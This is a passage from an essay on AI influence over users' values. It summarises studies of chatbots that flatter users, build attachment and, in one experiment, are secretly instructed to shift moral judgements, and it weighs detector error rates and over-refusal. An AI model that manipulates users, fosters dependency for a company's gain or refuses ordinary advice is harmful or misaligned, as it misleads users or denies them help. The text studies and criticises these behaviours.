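*Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma and colleagues, is the first large study of this kind of influence in real conversations. It analyses a random sample of 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 and distinguishes three ways an AI can leave someone less able to run her own life. Reality distortion makes her beliefs less accurate. Value-judgement distortion leads her to judgements that don't reflect her own values. Action distortion leads her to act against those values.

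Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, press her into ranking economic needs above it, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't say what she thinks. The first distortion concerns truth. The other two call for versions of the true-self test, which are hard to apply because a transcript rarely shows what someone's own values are. The researchers therefore measured the potential for distortion, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it. For values, they looked for users handing their moral judgements over to the AI, and for actions, they looked for users handing over decisions that depend on their values.

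Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as requests for help with code, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of the three distortions in these conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely: vulnerability, attachment to the AI, dependence on it and treating it as an authority.

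To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, for a total of 350 labels. Opus gave the same rating as the person for 74% of the labels and was within one step for 96%. A classifier that always answered "mild" would also be within one step of every label except "severe", so the 96% is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. In a separate check, the screening model filtered out about 12% of the conversations in which Opus found something moderate or severe.

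Severe potential was rare. Anthropic reports it in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild potential appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software. Severe potential for reality distortion is rare, but even at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily.

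Most of the users actively sought advice, asking whether they were in the wrong or what they should say, and they usually accepted the answer. There were signs that someone had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that someone had acted against their values in 0.018%. Some of these latter users sent a partner a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it.

Users tended to rate conversations with moderate or severe potential favourably on the feedback buttons, unless they came to regret acting on them. Ratings were also low where there were signs of distorted value judgements, but that result is uncertain because the researchers found no confirmed examples to check the classifier for those signs against. Moderate and severe potential became more common in this data between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say whether the model changed,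 the users changed, or users chose different conversations to rate.

The study can't show lasting change, because it treats each conversation in isolation. Over the course of 300 conversations, the companion's user might drop her friends even if no single conversation was rated worse than mild. The study found no case in its main sample in which Claude had actually distorted someone's values. But its method depended on users showing in the same conversation that something had gone wrong, and a person whose values have changed may see nothing to regret.

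### Influence over several weeks

Experiments with repeated sessions are closer to the companion's case. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make its replies warmer and more relationship-seeking, or colder and more formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to different versions of the model for short conversations every weekday for four weeks.

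At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Yet people's sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew over the month, and grew faster with the warm versions. For 23% of all participants, liking fell while this sadness rose. Kirk and colleagues call this pattern a signal of dependency, though much weaker than a diagnosis of addiction. They estimate that one more person shows it for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 if the conversations are also personal. The warm versions did not improve emotional or social health.

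Another 1,506 people had only one conversation. A month later, those who had talked to a warm version wanted AI companionship no more than those who had talked to a cold one. Four weeks of talking to a warm version did increase that desire, so a check on any single conversation could easily have missed the effect.

A chatbot's memory of a user may matter less than repeated conversation. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. They felt closer to it as the days passed, whether or not it knew anything about them. In two of the three groups, they also became less comfortable asking other people for advice. Every group used a chatbot, so their answers might have changed even without one.

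In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a neutral chatbot felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points out of 7. Among those who used a sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in their satisfaction with their social lives. The trial suggests that the developer of a companion chatbot could occasionally ask users who understands them best. The answers might reveal more about a user than any single transcript.

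*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured moral judgements directly. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to push their ratings towards the other end. Among the 47 who returned two weeks later, ratings of the acts they had judged harshly fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and 6.81 at follow-up. Ratings of acts they had discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change significantly.

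Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, though Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled this out as an explanation. They also infer that participants didn't notice the influence, because participants found the two chatbots equally convincing. This is weak evidence, since nobody asked participants whether the chatbot had been steering them. The experiment measures how far people's views moved, not whether the arguments that moved them were good, so we can't use it to distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion.

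### When most alarms are false

Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 seriously distorts a user's beliefs or values, and a detector catches 95% of those conversations (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the rest (its specificity). In 100,000 conversations, it would catch 95 of the 100 distorting ones and wrongly flag 4,995 of the other 99,900. Only about 2% of its 5,090 alarms would be correct. Someone who has one harmless conversation a day would set off a false alarm about every three weeks.

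The classifier that Sharma and colleagues used must be far more specific than this, because it flagged only 76 of every 100,000 conversations as having severe potential for reality distortion. But if it wrongly flagged 1 harmless conversation in 2,000, about 50 of those 76 would be false alarms, compared with about 10 if it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000. A check on 50 conversations can't distinguish these error rates.

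Alarms are more reliable when the problem is common. According to Anthropic figures quoted by Willison (2026), Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. At a rate of 25%, about 86% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A developer can also make a common fault rarer through training. After Anthropic added training data on guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in conversations about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6.

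For rare and serious distortion, a second detector would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. When both raised an alarm, they would then be right about 27% of the time. But two models given the same transcript will probably make similar mistakes. Asking the user is more useful because she knows things that the transcript leaves out.

An AI that refused to continue after every alarm would stop 95 harmful conversations but wrongly turn away 4,995 people. Many of those people would be asking about a divorce or a diagnosis, and some would have nobody else to ask. A milder response would harm them much less. The AI can slow down, describe how the other person might see the quarrel, or ask the user what she thinks and whether she has discussed it with anyone else.

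Stronger measures need better evidence. For example, trained reviewers look at a case before OpenAI alerts a trusted contact. But a user who says he is about to kill himself needs help at once, even if the AI may have misunderstood him.

### The verdicts side by side

The table gives each test's verdict on the three standing cases.

| Test | Meat | Companion | Coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of change | Fails a speed limit; passes a core test if he already cared about animals | Fails a core test; may pass a speed limit | Counts against helping him |
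| Route | Passes | Probably fails, unless all words count as acceptable | Fails, because the exercises bypass reasoning |
| Consent beforehand | Passes | Fails, unless the sign-up screen explains the likely change | Passes if it explains its methods |
| True self | Passes if his earlier values gave him a reason | Disputed | Passes, on his own account of himself |
| Approval afterwards | Passes | Passes, unless she would object to how it happened | Passes |
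| On/off comparison | Probably passes | May show a difference early on; little use after a year | Useful only before the exercises |
| Ability to change course | Passes | Unclear; fails if she has tried to cut down and can't | Passes, with some loss |
| Purpose | Passes, unless a company hid its aim | Fails, but a charity's version would pass | Passes while the company's interests match his |

The consent and purpose tests come closest to what most people would presumably say about the three cases. A good reason to combine them is that a company could get around either test alone, but not both in the same way. An honest sign-up screen could satisfy the consent test without changing the reason for the flattery, and a charity with kind motives could pass the purpose test without telling the user what to expect.

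### A procedure in five steps

Nobody has tried the following procedure, which is a proposal based on the tests above.

1. Rule out deception and bypassing. The AI drops any claim that is false, and any selection of true claims that would mislead. It uses methods that bypass reasoning only with the specific permission described in step 3.
2. Check whose purpose the influence serves. The AI doesn't follow instructions to put someone else's interests ahead of the user's. It may argue honestly on behalf of others, such as children at risk of malaria, if it is open about doing so. The developer checks what the training rewarded.
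3. Check for a request or permission. A user who raises a topic has permitted honest argument about it. Weakening a desire or building an attachment needs specific permission, which the user can withdraw.
4. Protect the ability to change course. The AI prefers methods that the user can stop and reverse, supports her other sources of advice, and never pleads with her to stay.
5. Before a large change in values, offer an on/off comparison. The user answers once with the influence present and once after a break from it, then compares her reasons. She may decline.

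Deception comes first because permission can't excuse it. Someone who agrees because of a lie doesn't know what she is agreeing to. The first three steps mostly concern what the AI and its developer do, so they don't depend on detecting a rare condition in the user. The last two depend more on guesses about the user, so they call for offers and questions instead of refusals. The size of the change matters only as a reason to offer the comparison.

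Kanwal and Tran propose a rival list of five conditions, under which people's values should develop in ways that are coherent, endorsed on reflection, based on accurate beliefs, protected by limits on the AI's influence, and empowering. Their list is better suited to slow drift in which no single message is objectionable. But applying it requires a record of someone's values over months, which a chatbot rarely has. A developer could use the list to review long-term data from users who consent, while the chatbot follows the five steps in each conversation.

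### The companion and the coach

The companion fails the first step even if all its compliments are true, because it builds its user's attachment without giving her reasons, and she never specifically agreed to that. It also fails the second step, since the company tuned the flattery to keep her paying. The companion may have no way to detect this tuning. If its instructions only call for warmth, it could run the check honestly and find nothing wrong, so the company has to change the training.

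A redesigned companion could still be friendly. It would explain at the start that some users grow more attached than they expected, and it would let her say goodnight without an argument. When she talked about cancelling the holiday with her old friends, it would suggest that she write down her reasons and decide after a few days away from the app. If she still wanted to cancel, it would accept her decision. The company might lose fewer customers than it feared. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the cold versions became slightly more engaging with each session, while the warm ones became less engaging.

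The coach starts with a method that bypasses reasoning, so it needs the drinker's specific permission. It describes the exercises, including the one that links alcohol with being sick, and warns him that he may lose the ability to enjoy drinking. It asks how much he drinks and sends him to a doctor first if quitting abruptly could be dangerous. It can't verify his answer, so it should explain the danger of stopping suddenly whatever he says.

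He then gives permission and sets a date to review it. The fourth step is a reason to try weakening the craving before making alcohol disgusting. For the fifth, he writes down what he wants, once on Monday morning and once on Friday night, and reads both answers before the exercises begin. If he still wants to go ahead, the coach can help him.

### A request it wrongly approves

Suppose a woman with anorexia asks the same coach to help her stop wanting food. The coach tells her nothing false, serves only the goal she set, and has her specific permission for every exercise. She can stop whenever she likes, at least at first. She gives the same answer on Monday and on Friday, because her wish to be thin doesn't come and go like the drinker's craving. The procedure therefore allows the coach to help her starve.

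Her request has the same form as the drinker's, but alcohol is ruining his life while food is keeping her alive, and none of the five steps tests for that difference. The procedure needs a further check for serious harm, like the one in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. That check is easy to apply to starvation but much harder with a man who asks to stop wanting children because his wife doesn't want any. Someone would have to judge whether the change was good for him, and a rule about how minds may change can't settle that.

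### Honest arguments withheld

The procedure could also make an AI too timid. Suppose an assistant treats the meat conversation as a large change in values, asks permission before each argument and advises the user to wait a week before reaching a conclusion. The user asked what was wrong with eating animals, and these precautions would get in the way of an answer.

If developers train a model to score well on automated measures of influence, it might give the same advice with a disclaimer attached, or no advice at all. On the scale that Sharma and colleagues used, an AI shows mild potential for value-judgement distortion if it answers with a firm yes when a user asks whether it was wrong to ghost someone after three dates. In their test of a preference model, a response could be marked down for directly answering a value question that the user had asked the AI to decide. They also noticed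 that their grader sometimes rated two otherwise identical pieces of advice differently because one included a phrase such as "but you know best".

Withholding an opinion can also influence people. If a man asks whether he was wrong to read his daughter's diary, and the AI only asks him what he values, he may go away thinking he did nothing wrong. Under the third step, his question already gives the AI all the permission it needs to answer honestly.
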